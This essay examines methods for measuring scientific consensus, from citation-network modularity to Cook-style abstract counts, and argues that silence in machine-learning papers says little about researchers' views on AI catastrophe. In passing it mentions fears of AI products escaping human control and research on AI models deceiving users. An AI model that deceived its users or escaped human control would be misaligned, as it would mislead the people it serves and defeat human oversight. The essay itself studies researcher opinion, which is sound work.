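*The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), by the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman, examines how papers on a question cite one another and whether those citations divide the literature into camps. Because almost every paper cites others, this method can include papers that state no position without interpreting their silence.

adams and Light (2015), in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, explain the steps. A researcher collects the papers on a question and links each one to the papers it cites. A program then looks for communities, which are groups of papers that mostly cite each other. A score called *modularity* measures how sharply the network divides into communities. It compares the share of citations that stay inside communities with the share one would expect by chance. If modularity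 falls and stays low, Shwed and Bearman infer that the field has reached a consensus. Nobody has to decide whether a paper endorses anything.

Shwed and Bearman tried this method on questions with accepted answers, such as whether smoking or coffee causes cancer. A grant summary on Grantome lists two more cases as contested: whether mobile phones cause cancer, and whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is linked to autism. Their *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012) describes three patterns. Climate research follows a "spiral", in which answers quickly lead to new questions in new areas. Smoking research in the 1950s was "cyclical", because it stagnated around old questions. Research on autism and vaccines was "flat", with scientists responding to irrelevant criticism from outside.

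Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark objected that the method treats all citations alike, although a scientist may cite a paper in order to attack it. Shwed and Bearman replied that their critics misunderstood the role of communities, and that sorting friendly citations from hostile ones would require the expert judgement they wanted to avoid. This is a reasonable defence of the method's neutrality, but it means that modularity can show that a field has stopped dividing into camps without showing what the field agrees on. When adams and Light used the method on research about the children of same-sex couples, someone still had to read the papers to know that the accepted answer was "no differences".

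A minority can also escape detection if its members don't cite one another. In *Clouding climate science*, Light, Theis and colleagues (2023) found that scientists who reject the climate consensus do not form a coherent network, and described them as a disparate group of idiosyncratic scientists. This fits the other evidence that dissent is rare, but a measure designed to find groups is poorly suited to counting isolated dissenters.

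The method would be even less informative about AI researchers' views on catastrophe. Researchers who work on image recognition have no reason to cite papers on extinction, so a search for papers about extinction would leave out most of the field. A network of all machine-learning papers would include everyone, but its communities would probably be subfields such as vision and language, whose members may hold any view on catastrophe.

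### Why machine-learning papers are silent

Most machine-learning research doesn't depend on any view about catastrophe. A program that recognises faces works equally well whether the chance of human extinction is zero or one in two. An author who is terrified of advanced AI and one who finds the fear absurd could write the same abstract, so the likelihood ratio for an abstract's silence about risk is close to 1.

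AI research also has no equivalent of Powell's reward for refuting the theory. No experiment today can show that a catastrophe will never happen, so sceptics have no decisive result to publish. Worried researchers can show that a current system behaves dangerously, but that doesn't settle whether a catastrophe will happen either. Both groups can write essays, but a count of research abstracts would mostly miss them.

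When geologists leave plate tectonics out of an abstract, they may be presupposing a theory their whole field accepts. AI researchers have no such theory of catastrophic risk, and they don't even agree on its usual premises. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% of their survey respondents thought AGI was inevitable. They also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The two results are compatible, since AGI could come from a new approach, but they suggest that researchers disagree about whether AGI will arrive and how.

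Even the meaning of "agree" is unclear, because the claim is a forecast to which people assign different probabilities. Someone who gives catastrophe a 7% chance counts as agreeing or disagreeing only once we choose a threshold. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 51% of respondents agreed at a threshold of 10%, but only 26% at 25%. The threshold also affects the likelihood ratio by changing who counts as disagreeing. At 1%, the people who disagree think a catastrophe is nearly impossible, while at 50% they include people who are very frightened and may be campaigning about it.

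Some researchers have a view and a reason to hide it. An employee who thinks the company's product could escape human control may fear losing their job, and a contract may forbid a former employee to criticise the company. A professor may worry that talk of extinction sounds like science fiction. Because these pressures silence worried people, they make silence slightly better evidence of concern. But someone who works at a company that stresses the danger, or has a grant to study it, has a reason to keep doubts about it private. About a quarter of the first signers of the 2026 letter from AI company employees withheld their names, so such pressures exist even where employers approve of speaking out. We can't say which way these pressures move the ratio without measuring how much each one silences people.

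Company pressure probably affects only a minority of authors directly, since 77% of respondents to the UCL survey worked at universities or research organisations. For most authors, the simpler explanation for an abstract that states no position is that the paper was about something else.

### A Cook-style count of machine-learning abstracts

No well-known study has sorted machine-learning abstracts by their position on catastrophic risk. If a team did this with Cook and colleagues' seven levels, it would almost certainly put nearly all the abstracts at level 4, which means no position.

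The closest evidence is on how often papers mention harm of any kind. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane et al., 2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, dating from 2008–09 and 2018–19. Only 15% linked their project to a societal need, and 1% discussed its potential for harm. Authors may mention harm more often now that their systems are widely used, but catastrophe is only one of many harms they could mention.

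Even papers about AI safety are often not about catastrophic risk. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed the AI safety literature and found many papers on practical problems with current systems, such as inputs designed to fool them. Counting such papers as agreement that AI could cause a catastrophe would misrepresent many of them.

If the team rated 10,000 abstracts and found 45 that endorsed the claim and five that rejected it (these numbers are invented), the count would settle little.

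| Treatment of the 9,950 silent abstracts | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Set aside | 90% |
| Counted as agreement | 99.95% |
| Kept in the denominator as not agreeing | 0.45% |

If 45 papers affirmed the risk and 5 rejected it, the 90% agreement would look like the climate consensus, but it would cover only 50 papers, mostly by people who chose to work on the subject. Researchers who think the danger is imaginary rarely devote their research to disproving it, so the 90% would be weak evidence of what the rest of the field believes.

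Implicit endorsements would also be hard to count. If raters treated AI papers as Cook and colleagues' raters treated papers on storing carbon in soil, they might count a paper on stopping AI models from deceiving their users as an implicit endorsement of the view that AI poses a catastrophic risk, even if its author only wanted customer service chatbots to answer honestly. The raters' rule for such papers could easily change the number of endorsements tenfold.

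Asking AI researchers to rate their own full papers would help less than it did for climate. Just over half of the climate papers whose abstracts stated no position turned out to endorse human-caused warming in the full text. A paper on face recognition probably never mentions extinction, so its author would have to rate it as taking no position, whatever they believed.

### Silence as a sign of little concern

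A serious argument supports the opposite inference, that silent AI researchers are not worried. Anyone who believed their own field might kill everyone would have an overwhelming reason to say so. The duty to object that Lackey describes is strongest when an objection could prevent great harm, and adding a sentence to a paper takes little effort. Powell's question about climate scientists can also be reversed to ask whether so many researchers would devote their careers to a technology they thought might end humanity. On this view, their silence and their choice of work both suggest that they think the danger is low.

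The argument depends on worried researchers usually speaking up, but they evidently don't, at least in their papers. Suppose half of AI researchers are worried, meaning they give a catastrophe at least a 10% chance, and that they write half of the papers. Suppose also that 1% of papers discuss potential harm, as Birhane and colleagues found, and that worried researchers wrote all of those. Then 98% of worried researchers' papers are silent, compared with 100% of everyone else's, so a paper's silence lowers the chance that its author is worried only from 50% to 49.5%.

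If the starting chance is 25% instead of 50%, it falls to about 24%. The effect has to be small because when 99% of papers are silent, the silent ones can hardly differ from papers overall. For the same reason, silence in machine-learning papers can't be good evidence of concern either.

Some frightened researchers have written articles, signed letters or resigned. A defender of the argument could say that any frightened researcher would do such things, so papers are the wrong place to look. But Lackey's account also explains why many would not. The duty to object weakens when others are already objecting, and prominent researchers such as Yoshua Bengio have warned about catastrophe for years. A worried doctoral student could reasonably think that speaking out would add little and might damage their career. Sceptics have well-known spokesmen too, so unworried researchers can also leave the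 debate to others.

Working on AI is weaker evidence than it seems that someone considers the technology safe. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, signed the 2023 statement on extinction while building some of the most advanced AI systems. Hundreds of his employees signed the 2026 letter and went on working there. People may build a technology they consider dangerous because they expect large benefits, or because they think others would build it less carefully.

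Surveys of researchers are better evidence of limited concern than silence in their papers. In the UCL survey, only 9% said that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. But few researchers seem indifferent. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, who classed 41% as ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits, and only 0.2% as indifferent. Bao and colleagues asked about AI's risks in general, so these answers don't show how many scientists fear extinction. They do show that a field can publish thousands of papers that never mention harm without being indifferent to it.

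AI Impacts could measure the likelihood ratio for AI researchers by adding just one question to its survey. After asking for the chance of a catastrophe, it could ask whether respondents had ever stated a view on the subject in public. The answers would show how often worried and unworried researchers stay silent, at least among those willing to answer a survey.
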